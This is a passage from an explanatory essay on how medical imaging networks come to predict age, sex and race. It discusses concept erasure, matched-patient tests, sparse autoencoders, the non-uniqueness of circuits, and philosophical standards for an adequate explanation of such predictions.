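To test for use directly, researchers can remove the information and see what happens to the diagnoses. Concept erasure does this inside the network. Think of the features of one image as a point h in a space with as many dimensions as there are features. If older patients tend to lie further along some direction d, whose length is 1, then

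h̃ = h − (h·d)d

moves every patient to the same position along d and leaves the other directions alone. For example, with d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), the position along d is 2.6, and subtracting 2.6d leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose position along d is zero. To erase several attributes, researchers take directions at right angles to one another, stack them as the rows of a matrix D, and compute

h̃ = (I − DᵀD)h

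where I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged.

Sharma defined the age direction as the difference between the average features of patients aged 60 or over and those of younger patients, and the sex direction as the same difference between male and female patients. He erased both directions, then retrained a simple disease classifier on the remaining features. The drop in the classifier's AUC measures how much diagnostic performance was lost through erasure.

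He found the largest drops in AUC on PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs of 87 eyes with glaucoma and 333 healthy eyes. The AUC fell by 0.057 for RETFound, a retinal foundation model, 0.090 for DINOv2, a network trained on everyday images, and 0.032 for a third network. Such drops could come from a shortcut or from a real resemblance between the signs of glaucoma and those of age.

### A test with matched patients

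Sharma paired each diseased eye with a healthy eye from someone no more than two years older or younger. Age no longer predicts the diagnosis among these pairs, so a classifier gains nothing by using it as a shortcut. But if glaucoma and ageing look alike, erasing age should still harm diagnosis.

Erasing any two directions can remove something useful, so the test needs a control. Sharma randomly reassigned the ages and sexes among the patients, computed new directions from the shuffled data and erased those instead. The quantity of interest is

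excess cost = cost of erasing real age and sex − average cost of erasing shuffled age and sex

He repeated the matching 20 times, because a single set of pairs might be unusual.

Matching on age gave 79 pairs in PAPILA. The average drop in performance from erasure was now 0.003 for DINOv2 and slightly below zero for the other two networks, and none of the three had a positive average excess drop. The classifiers could still detect glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80. In another retinal dataset, and for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, some drop remained after matching on age but disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex. He concludes that shortcuts best explain every drop he measured.

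Sharma built cases with known answers to find out how small an effect the test could detect. In one, he invented diagnoses that depended on true age, so any excess drop in performance would be a false alarm. The test gave false alarms for DINOv2 in three of six trials, the largest being 0.005, and he treats smaller effects as undetectable.

In another case, he shifted the features of diseased eyes along the age direction, so that the disease did resemble ageing. With a shift of half a standard deviation, erasure reduced performance on all patients by 0.125, up from 0.022, but the excess reduction after matching was only 0.007. With a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the excess was 0.004, which is too small to count. The retrained classifier could rebuild most of the erased signal from correlated features, so the test could miss a fairly strong resemblance between disease and ageing.

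Sharma measured the 0.005 limit on datasets larger than PAPILA. With PAPILA's 79 pairs, the uncertainty is much greater. For an earlier layer of DINOv2, the 95% confidence interval for a single matching ran from a loss of 0.033 to a gain of 0.029. After matching, no loss is detectable on PAPILA, but a loss of a few hundredths is still possible.

Other evidence from PAPILA does favour a shortcut, at least for RETFound. Nearly all of its drop in AUC (0.051 of 0.057) came from comparisons between age bands, where a shortcut would help. The split was less clear for DINOv2, where comparisons within age bands accounted for 0.034 of the 0.090 drop. Fine-tuning RETFound on PAPILA, meaning training some of its own layers further, left its AUC almost unchanged but made it more dependent on age. In healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and the patient's age rose from 0.26 to almost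 0.5.

Sharma also compared the ten healthy PAPILA eyes with the highest glaucoma scores and the ten with the lowest. The high-scoring group was 15 years older on average. An ophthalmologist who did not know the scores or ages estimated the relative size of the hollow in the optic disc, the main visible sign of glaucoma, and her estimates were similar for both groups. But she rated five of the eight high-scoring eyes whose image quality she graded as fair or poor, and none of the nine low-scoring ones. RETFound might be responding to blur, which is more common in photographs of older people. So even if the shortcut depends on age, we still don't know which age-related property of the image RETFound uses.

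The word "shortcut" also covers quite mild effects here. Sharma describes cataract as a disease without a shortcut because the networks detected it about as well in patients matched for age. Yet erasing age and sex lowered the cataract classifiers' scores by about 0.01 on all patients, and this drop also disappeared after matching, a pattern he calls a shortcut elsewhere.

In Sharma's comparison, how strongly a network encoded an attribute did not predict how much its diagnoses depended on that attribute. RETFound's features accounted for 65% of the variation in age on PAPILA and DINOv2's for 34%, but erasing age harmed DINOv2's diagnoses more. The 2024 study by Yang and colleagues found the opposite tendency. However, it compared thousands of networks trained for the same diagnoses on the same images, while Sharma compared a few ready-made networks with very different training. Encoding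 may therefore be a reasonable warning sign when comparing similarly trained networks, but a poor one when their training differs widely.

Neither of Sharma's retinal datasets records ethnicity, and he did not test race on the X-rays. The Boston and Stanford collections record race, so researchers could run the matched test for it there. They would have to match patients on more than age and sex, because images of patients of the same age and sex can still come from different machines or departments.

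### What linear erasure leaves behind

After erasure, simple probes could no longer recover age or sex from the features. Sharma also used LEACE, a method that provably prevents any linear classifier (one based on a weighted sum) from recovering the chosen attribute. The proof does not cover other classifiers. For example, a feature might be close to 0 in young patients and either −2 or 2, equally often, in old ones. A weighted sum cannot separate the groups because their averages are the same, but squaring the feature separates them perfectly.

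A small neural network could tell from RETFound's features whether a patient in the larger retinal dataset was 60 or over, with an AUC of 0.722. After erasure with LEACE, its AUC was still 0.721. On PAPILA, the AUC after erasure was between 0.60 and 0.80, depending on the network and the erasure method.

Linear erasure may be enough to stop a hospital's disease classifier from using age if the classifier is a weighted sum, but a classifier with layers of its own can recover age from information the erasure left in place. This also limits erasure as a test of whether a network uses an attribute. An unchanged diagnosis could mean that the network never used the attribute, or that it uses the attribute in a way the erasure did not block.

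### Sparse autoencoders

Erasure can show that a direction matters, but the direction has no description beyond the label that researchers used to find it. A sparse autoencoder tries to break the features into parts that people can recognise. The idea behind it is that a network represents more properties than it has features, so each feature takes part in representing several of them. The autoencoder rewrites the features h as a much longer list of units z, of which only a few can be active for any image:

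z = the k largest entries of W(h − b), with all others set to zero

ĥ = Vz + b

Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the constants b to minimise the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², averaged over many images. Researchers hope that, because many units are available and few are active at once, each will represent one property, but the training objective does not favour properties that a doctor would recognise.

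Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on two foundation models, using 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. They organised each autoencoder's units into four nested levels and minimised the reconstruction error averaged over the levels, so the first few units must give a rough reconstruction by themselves and later ones add detail.

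Classifiers of anatomy had an AUC of 0.907 when they used all the features of BiomedParse, a network trained on medical images. With only ten units, they had an AUC of about 0.80, or 87.8% of the full value. That percentage overstates their performance, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The ten units achieved 73% of the full features' improvement over chance, which is still a large share for so few units.

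As a control, the team trained autoencoders on a network with random weights. The best one accounted for 91.5% of the variation in that network's features, close to the 94.1% for the trained network, but the random features were of little use for identifying anatomy. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder's units correspond to anything meaningful.

A language model then described what each unit responds to, based on images that strongly activated the unit and on recorded details such as body region and patient demographics. A second copy of the model tried to pick the right description from five. It succeeded for 83 of 100 units from DINOv3, a general-purpose network, and 70 of 100 from BiomedParse. Guessing would get about 20 right. But the second copy was given the same images that were used to write the description. A harder test would check whether the description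 predicts which new images activate the unit. No clinician checked the descriptions, and the scans excluded diseased anatomy.

The 100 units were also the easiest to describe. Wesp and colleagues ranked units by how consistently the images that activated them most showed the same few organs. A unit that responded to the grain of the image or the contrast setting would be active for many different organs and rank low. Researchers studying race would want to examine those low-ranking units.

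Sharma trained autoencoders with 8,192 units on the retinal networks and found that many units combined several kinds of information. Of the 20 RETFound units that best predicted glaucoma, seven were also among the 20 that best predicted age, compared with 0.3 expected by chance. Yet the matched test had found no sign that glaucoma detection relied on a resemblance to ageing, so finding age and glaucoma information in the same unit doesn't prove that the diagnosis needs both.

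He then removed all the units correlated with sex or age. The AUC for reading sex from the RETFound units hardly changed, from 0.559 to 0.551, while the AUC for detecting one eye disease fell from 0.823 to 0.762. This suggests that information about sex is spread thinly over many units that each look unimportant alone, but the evidence is weak because an AUC of 0.559 is close to chance, so there was little to remove. Chest X-ray features would be a much better test, because Sharma could read sex from them with an AUC of 0.99.

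### When a unit has no name

Suppose an autoencoder trained on a race classifier isolates a unit that is more active in Black patients' X-rays, and the classifier becomes much less accurate when the unit is removed. Suppose also that radiologists find nothing in common among the images that activate it most. A language model asked to describe the unit would probably still produce a description, so an automatic description is poor evidence that a good one exists.

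The unit would still be useful, because researchers could treat its activity as a measurement. They could adjust the contrast of an image and see whether the activity changed, compare X-rays of one patient taken on two machines, or check whether the activity rose with bone density measured by another scan. If the activity varied with the voltage of the X-ray tube, they could describe it clearly in terms of physics, although radiologists have no word for how the effect looks. If it varied with nothing that anyone had measured, they would know where the network stores the information but not which property of the image it represents.

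People can also reject a unit that has a good explanation. The ophthalmologist in Sharma's study, who did not know what the units predicted, judged 13 of 19 RETFound units clinically meaningful. One of the units she rejected responded to haze and predicted cataract well. A cataract clouds the lens, which makes a photograph of the retina hazy, so haze is a sensible sign of the disease even though it is not a feature of the retina.

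Other units may have no name because they are artifacts of the autoencoder. Wesp and colleagues trained 32 versions for each network, with between 1,024 and 8,192 units and different limits on how many could be active, and chose the version that best combined performance with units specific to individual organs. A property that occupies one unit in one version may be divided among several in another. Before putting much effort into naming a unit, researchers should check that a similar one appears when they retrain the autoencoder.

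### Several internal accounts of the same behaviour

To describe a network's computation rather than just list its units, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that reproduces some behaviour, and try to work out what each part does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one such explanation can meet the usual standards.

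They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned to compute whether exactly one of two inputs was on. A network can do this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Or it could check for "first on, second off" and for "first off, second on", and output yes if either is true. Both procedures give the same answer for all four possible inputs, but their intermediate steps differ.

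One way to find the right procedure is to isolate parts of the network that give the correct answers by themselves and interpret their neurons. Méloux and colleagues found many such parts that made no errors, and several consistent interpretations of each. The alternative is to start with a procedure and search the network for it. Researchers replace the activity of some neurons with their activity for a different input, and check whether the answer changes as the procedure predicts. Two different procedures passed this test perfectly in the same network, each in several places.

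Some disagreements between explanations of how a network works internally are harmless. A network that recognises an enlarged heart might divide the heart's width by the chest's and compare the result with a half, or it might halve the chest's width and compare that with the heart's. Both methods would give the same answer for every X-ray, and Méloux and colleagues note that one could settle for an explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it.

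Other disagreements matter, because two accounts can match on ordinary images and differ on unusual ones. In the invented hospital, the width of the heart and the height of the collarbones each showed whether a patient was in bed, but they would give different answers for a standing patient with an enlarged heart. A network might contain both computations. Someone who found only the heart measurement and confirmed that it was sufficient could reasonably, but wrongly, report that the network works by measuring hearts.

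Large networks do have this kind of redundancy, at least when they process language. Yavuz (2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*) gave three small language models questions with an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. He then replaced the activity of 12 neurons with their activity for the simpler question about the country. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the intermediate answer ("France") more likely than the correct one ("Paris").

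He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the change alone. In those cases, two researchers could each have shown by experiment that a different subset controls the answer, and published accounts with no neurons in common.

Yavuz also found that the most common experiment, setting some neurons to zero, can make neurons appear to contain knowledge that they don't. In a multiple-choice task about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced a model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones did almost nothing. But when he gave the selected neurons their values from other questions instead, the margin hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so it could not have indicated which capital was correct, although the model needed that constant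 input to work properly.

A researcher who zeroes a unit in an X-ray network and sees the race predictions collapse could wrongly conclude that the unit carries information about race. To check, the researcher can replace the unit's activity with its value from another patient, once from the same racial group and once from a different one. If the unit does carry information about race, the second replacement should shift the prediction more than the first. If neither has any effect, the unit was only supplying something the network needs for every image.

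## What an adequate explanation would have to do

A researcher who finds a unit that carries information about race, or a difference in contrast between two groups of X-rays, has found part of an explanation. To judge how much is missing, we need a standard for explanations. Philosophers of science have proposed several, and each includes something that research on medical images needs.

### Describing a mechanism

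*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that cross a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, crossing and binding are the activities. A description of the form A → B → C is complete only if someone can say what activity each arrow stands for.

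For race in a chest X-ray, the causal chain runs from the patient's body and circumstances through the staff who position the patient, the machine, the software that adjusts the contrast and the resulting pixels to the network's score. Researchers can name plausible activities linking each step to the next, but they don't know which of these activities carry the difference between racial groups. Machamer and colleagues call an account with such gaps a sketch, as opposed to a schema, an abstract description that omits details scientists could fill in with known parts.

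An explanation can have no gaps and still be false. In 1954 James Watson proposed that the building blocks of proteins fall into holes along a strand of RNA, and that the shapes of the holes determine the order of the building blocks. His proposal made sense of how cells build proteins and fitted the evidence of the time. But biologists then found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA seemed to be, is very similar in species whose DNA is very different. That RNA therefore could not have had enough differently shaped holes. Bone density similarly makes the prediction of race intelligible, since denser bones would look brighter and a network could measure brightness, but the coherence of this explanation is not evidence that it is true.

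*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) distinguishes explanations from models that only summarise data. Craver's example is Ptolemy, whose models traced the planets' paths across the night sky without explaining them. A race classifier with an AUC of 0.97 is similar. It predicts the label very well, but we still need to explain how it does so.

### Saying what would make a difference

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, starts from the questions that an explanation lets us answer, which he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The strength of the electric field near a long charged wire is

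E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The formula explains the field because it tells us what would happen if we doubled the charge or moved further away. It also tells us that replacing copper with iron would make no difference.

Prediction alone isn't enough for an explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving its needle won't cause one. Woodward therefore requires that a test of whether X affects Y change X through an intervention. The intervention must be the only source of the change in X, affect Y only through X, and not be correlated with Y's other causes.

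These conditions are hard to meet when X is the height of the collarbones in an X-ray and Y is a network's score for race. A generator that adds monitoring wires when it changes collarbone height violates the second condition. Comparing real patients with high and low collarbones violates the third, because high collarbones occur alongside the other features typical of bedside images.

A relationship is invariant if it continues to hold under some range of interventions, even if not under all of them. An equation relating a plant's height to water and fertiliser can explain its growth even though the equation would fail if someone heated the plant to 1,000°C. Similarly, a rule relating contrast to the race score would still explain adults' scores if it held for adults but failed for children.

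The origin question looks harder to fit into this framework, since nobody can change a patient's race and keep everything else the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* notes that causes need not be things people can manipulate, as the moon's effect on the tides shows. Researchers can still intervene later in the causal chain. For example, a hospital could position all its patients by the same rule and check whether images still differed between groups.

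### Possible and actual explanations

A how-possibly explanation describes how something could come about, whereas a how-actually explanation describes how it does. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) illustrates the difference with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a checkerboard with two kinds of coin. A coin moves whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds the board is segregated, even though a coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind.

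This shows that mild preferences could segregate a city. To know whether they did segregate any actual city, we need evidence about why people move. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". She argues that it, more than the opacity of neural networks, prevents us from using them to understand the world.

Her comparison of two networks is closely related to attribute inference. One network distinguishes skin cancers from healthy moles, and the other predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Given five photographs of each person in a pair, one gay and one straight, the second network identified the gay person in 91% of male pairs and 83% of female pairs. The researchers took this result as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation.

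The mole network and the face network are equally opaque, but doctors already had extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. The face photographs came from dating websites, and the network partly tracked grooming and how people pose for a profile, so its accuracy, though striking, was almost no evidence about hormones.

Sullivan's argument works well for the origin question. Knowing every weight in a race classifier would not reveal why Black patients at some hospital have darker images. The argument doesn't settle the other two questions, because they are about the network itself, and Sullivan accepts that opacity can prevent us from understanding how a model works.

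Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan has misidentified the gap in our knowledge. Jensen treats a network as a phenomenological model, which describes a pattern without its causes. She thinks the network's link to the data is sound, but that we don't know the causal mechanism behind the pattern. This seems to describe the chest X-ray case better. Tests at several hospitals leave little doubt that the images carry information about the race label, but how it gets there is uncertain. Some of the disagreement is about wording, though, since Sullivan also wants evidence about causes.

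More data of the same kind may not supply that evidence. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, shows why with a simulation of Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants that had round, yellow peas, the four combinations of shape and colour appeared in a ratio of 9:3:3:1. His theory of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a rival theory in which two independent weighted coin tosses determine shape and colour, each giving the dominant trait three times in four, whatever the parents' hereditary factors. No number of extra peas from the same cross could distinguish the two theories. Crossing a hybrid with a plant that has wrinkled, green peas would, because Mendel's theory then predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the rival still predicts 9:3:3:1.

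A few hundred pairs of X-rays, with each patient imaged at two tube voltages, could separate bone density from tube voltage, even though a million more X-rays collected in the usual way might not.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that any explanation drawn from a network should face tests that its rivals would fail. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a result e:

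power = [P(H|e) − P(H|not e)] / [P(H|e) + P(H|not e)]

Here P(H|e) is the probability of the hypothesis given the result. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the hypothesis is irrelevant to the result.

Suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 that networks don't need differences in tube voltage to predict race. If an AUC of 0.97 on ordinary images is equally likely whether or not they need them, observing it leaves that probability at 0.5, so the explanatory power is 0. Now suppose the voltage is held constant, and the AUC has a 0.9 probability of staying high if networks don't need voltage differences and a 0.1 probability if they do. If it stays high, the probability that they don't need them rises to 0.9, and if it doesn't, that probability falls to 0.1, so the power of a high AUC here is 0.8. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a high AUC at constant voltage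 would be much better evidence than a high AUC on ordinary images.

### Five requirements

Together these ideas suggest a checklist for any account of how networks infer a protected attribute:

1. It specifies the feature well enough for other people to measure it.
2. The feature, or the set of features, recovers most of the network's performance.
3. Changing the feature alone changes the prediction as the account says it should.
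4. The account holds on new data and for retrained networks.
5. It explains why the groups differ on the feature.

An adequate explanation must first name something measurable, because a vague account cannot be tested. Boge and Mosig ask that a hypothesis be precise enough for us to say what would count against it. "The ring around the optic disc is darker in men by 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1" meets this condition. "Texture" and "diffuse differences" do not, since almost any result is compatible with them.

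An explanation should account for most of the network's performance, so that a real but minor cue isn't mistaken for the whole explanation. How much counts as "most" is a matter of judgement, but the formula for combining weak cues gives a way to measure the share explained. On the d² scale, features would need an AUC of about 0.91 to supply half of what an AUC of 0.97 requires. Features that reach 0.75 therefore explain much less than they seem to. Comparing errors on individual patients also helps. If a classifier built from the proposed features misclassifies the same patients as the network, the two probably rely on much the same information.

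Even perfect recovery would not prove that the network uses those features, because it might use others correlated with them. An account therefore also needs an intervention that meets Woodward's conditions. The account should predict the direction and rough size of the effect beforehand. For example, if contrast is supposed to supply a third of the gap between two groups, equalising contrast should close about a third of it.

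Retraining matters because networks with equal accuracy can rely on different things. McCormick trained 60 small networks on the simulated peas, varying only the random element in training, and then tested them on a cross that was not in the training data. Even among those that performed nearly best on the original task, predictions differed from the average by 0.095, summed over the four types of pea. Adding labelled data from other crosses reduced this to 0.029.

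An explanation that fits only one race classifier could be correct about that classifier, and that may be enough for a hospital that has bought it. But it would not explain why networks in general can predict race.

An account could pass all of these tests without explaining why the groups differ, as the invented example of bedside X-rays showed. Evidence about the cause of the difference has to come from outside the network, from hospital records, measurements of the body or changes in procedure.

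Meeting the first three requirements would answer the signal question, and meeting the fifth would answer the origin question. The requirements only partly cover the computation. Editing an image and retraining a network show how the output behaves, which can rule out a proposed computation, but different circuits can produce the same behaviour. It seems reasonable to accept any account of the computation that correctly predicts the network's output on the images that matter, including images in which the cues conflict, such as an X-ray of a standing patient with an enlarged heart.

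### Three cases against the checklist

The table applies the checklist to the best available accounts of three results.

| Requirement | Sex in the retina | Race in heart ultrasound | Race in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable feature | met | partly met | partly met |
| Recovers most of the performance | partly met | partly met | partly met |
| Changing it alone changes the prediction | partly met | untested | partly met |
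| Holds on new data and retrained networks | partly met | partly met | partly met |
| Explains why the groups differ | untested | partly met | untested |

For sex in the retina, Delavari's team and Yamashita's both defined features that anyone can measure, but the features' main weakness is how well they predict sex. Yamashita's seven measurements had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.97 for Poplin's network. On the d² scale, that is about 17% of what the network's AUC requires, though the two studies used very different groups of people. Lang and colleagues changed a classifier's answer by making the vessels behind the retina more visible, but their generator may also have changed other things. Some features held up in new photographs, though only from the same hospital. Longer eyes in men might explain why the vessels behind the retina show through, but no study described here has tested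 this.

Duffy and colleagues attribute the prediction of race from heart ultrasound to patients' age, sex and illnesses, but do not identify what in the video reveals these. Recorded diagnoses predicted race as well as a network that saw one view of the heart, but not as well as four views combined. The team changed the mix of patients but not the content of the videos, so the editing test remains to be done. The networks also worked at a second hospital, though somewhat less well, while the comparison with diagnoses comes from one hospital. This account explains the origin of the signal better than the other two do, because hospital records show that the groups differ in their recorded diseases, though not why.

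For race in chest X-rays, the percentages of pixels at each grey level can be measured, but the three changes that Lang's panel described still need a numerical definition. Grey levels reached an AUC of 0.74 at best within a single source of images, about 12% of what an AUC of 0.97 requires. Lang's altered images changed the classifier's output, but the generator may have changed other features too. Grey levels carried some information at several hospitals, while the altered images were limited to one collection and one classifier. Body build, illness, positioning and equipment all remain possible reasons why the groups differ.

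The many "partly met" entries come from different studies of different features, so together they do not amount to an explanation. For example, the retinal features that researchers edited are different from the ones that held up in new photographs. To meet the standard, a single set of features would have to pass all five tests.

### Does the feature have to be readable?

The checklist requires a feature that people can measure, but not necessarily one they can recognise or name. This difference matters if the true explanation is a long weighted sum. Suppose a race classifier combines 45 independent cues, each with an AUC of 0.61, and researchers measure all of them and their weights. They would have a formula with 45 terms, none of which a radiologist could see.

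One view is that the 45-term formula would be a complete explanation. Woodward's plant equation is also a weighted sum, and he holds that such an equation explains as long as it stays correct when we intervene on its terms. We could use the 45-term formula to work out how the score changes if any cue changes. If people find it unsatisfying, the reason may be their own expectations rather than a flaw in the formula. Machamer and colleagues suggest that what scientists find intelligible changes over time and differs between fields. Hydrogen bonding was once an unfamiliar idea, but biologists now treat it as a point where an explanation can stop.

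The opposing view is that a formula nobody can grasp gives no understanding. Boge and Mosig describe understanding as a kind of grasp that includes knowing how to use what one knows, and they hold that people must be able to grasp the representation drawn from a network. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, makes understandability one of three conditions for learning science from AI, alongside accuracy and reproducibility. Experts must be able to connect the result with what they already know.

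The first view also faces a more awkward objection. If an explanation only had to answer what-if questions, the network would already be an adequate explanation of itself. Its millions of weights are also a formula, and anyone can alter an X-ray, run the network and read off exactly how the score changes.

Unlike the network's weights, each term in the 45-term formula refers to something outside the network. A researcher can measure a cue in a patient whose data the network has never processed, test whether it depends on the machine used, and check whether it differs between groups. Woodward adds that in a good causal model, one should be able to change each coefficient without disturbing the others. Each term then stands for a distinct mechanism. The weights of a trained network generally lack this independence, because changing an early layer alters the input to every later one.

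A long formula can also have a short summary. Suppose that 30 of the 45 cues come from how staff take the image and 15 from the body. Independent cues add up on the d² scale, so the first group would supply two-thirds of the total. If a hospital removed those 30 cues by standardising its procedures, the AUC would fall from 0.97 to about 0.86. A hospital manager could understand and use this summary without reading the list of cues. Sullivan similarly argues that someone who uses a climate model does not need to know which of two standard methods the computer uses to multiply a series of numbers.

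An adequate explanation need not use terms that radiologists recognise, but it must do more than reproduce the network's score. Its terms must be measurable independently of the network, and someone must be able to group them in a way that answers the question at hand. If the cues were too entangled for any such grouping, the second view would be right, and we could predict the network's behaviour in detail without knowing what to do about it.

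### Does anyone need the mechanism?

Many people who work on medical AI would say this standard is irrelevant. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus and no trend towards one over six years.

The best-known case against the requirement is *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, by the philosopher Alex John London (2019). He argues that doctors often don't know why treatments work, that theories about them have often been wrong, and that results from "rigorous empirical testing are frequently more reliable" than those theories. If doctors chose a less accurate system because they could understand it, he says, some patients would suffer avoidable harm. Other writers in the review cite drugs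 such as lithium and paracetamol, which doctors prescribe without fully knowing how they work.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion on technical grounds in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that current methods, such as saliency maps, can't be trusted to explain individual decisions. They recommend thorough internal and external validation and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use. Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner also worked on the Gichoya study, which likewise recommends audits by race.

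Their argument against saliency maps is convincing, but it only counts against bad explanations, not against an account that met the five requirements. London's argument goes further because it would apply even if good explanations were available but required some loss of accuracy.

Critics usually reply to London that a network is less like a drug than he suggests. Blackman and Veerapen quote some who say that a drug's effect usually carries over from a trial to ordinary practice, while a network can fail at another hospital in the same city. One network for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting in a Thai hospital led it to reject many photographs as ungradable.

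Blackman and Veerapen are not persuaded, because they see such failures as a matter of the quality of the algorithm and its training data, which developers can disclose without explaining any output. A doctor can check whether the training data included patients like theirs. A sensible-looking explanation also does not guarantee that a network will work elsewhere.

All of this is true, but it helps less with protected attributes than with most problems. A hospital could not learn from a list of the training patients' ages and races that the network depends on a contrast setting. It would find out from an audit after it had changed the setting, and for small groups the audit could take a long time. Among 1,000 X-rays at a hospital where 5% of patients are Black, there might be ten Black patients with fluid around the lungs. If the network detected seven or eight of them, the margin of error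 on its detection rate would be about 27 percentage points, so a serious gap between groups could go unnoticed for years.

Boge and Mosig use scurvy to show why mechanisms matter. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled trial that lemons cured it, and the British navy later issued them to all its sailors. Then the remedy began to fail, and for more than a century nobody knew why. Some suppliers had boiled the juice or stored it in copper, which destroys the active ingredient, and the navy had replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, which contain less of it. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures and made a cheap synthetic cure possible.

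Lemons saved many sailors long before anyone had heard of vitamin C, and testing every new batch of juice would have exposed the bad ones, as a defender of audits could point out. But that approach would have required a new trial after every change of fruit, container or recipe, whereas someone who knows the active ingredient can tell which changes matter.

A false mechanism can be worse than none if it stops people from looking further. McCormick recalls the theory that bad air causes disease. It was wrong, but the sanitary reforms it inspired often improved health, because filth and germs tend to occur together. Similarly, a hospital that blamed bone density for a gap in its error rates might adopt a correction that worked for some other reason, and take the improvement as proof that bone density was the cause.

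The two sides overlap most on repair. An audit is enough to choose the best repair, such as a new decision threshold, for one hospital. Predicting whether that repair will still work after the equipment or patients change requires knowing what the repair acts on.

McCormick, one of the stricter writers on this subject, accepts that much useful science and policy can be done without knowing the full mechanism. Partial evidence can rule out candidate mechanisms, set limits on the size of an effect and justify provisional action. He objects when researchers claim to have found a mechanism while several still fit the data. He proposes that such claims come with a "mechanism card" that lists their assumptions, the alternatives not yet ruled out and at least one test that could refute the claim.

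How much an explanation must do therefore depends on its use. A hospital deciding whether to keep using a product next year needs error rates for its own patients and can ignore the checklist. If it is about to replace its X-ray machines, it needs to know whether the network relies on something the new machines will change. For that, it needs a measured feature and an editing test on its own network, but not a theory of why the groups differ. Someone who wants to remove the difference from the next dataset does need that theory, because if the difference comes from how staff position patients, adding more patients will not correct it.

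In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that when an error would do more harm, we should demand better outside validation and more transparency about the model. A claim that networks have found an unknown anatomical difference between racial groups would carry a high risk of harm because, if false, it could shape how doctors treat millions of people. Anyone who makes that claim should have to meet all five requirements, including direct measurements of the body that don't depend on how the image was taken.
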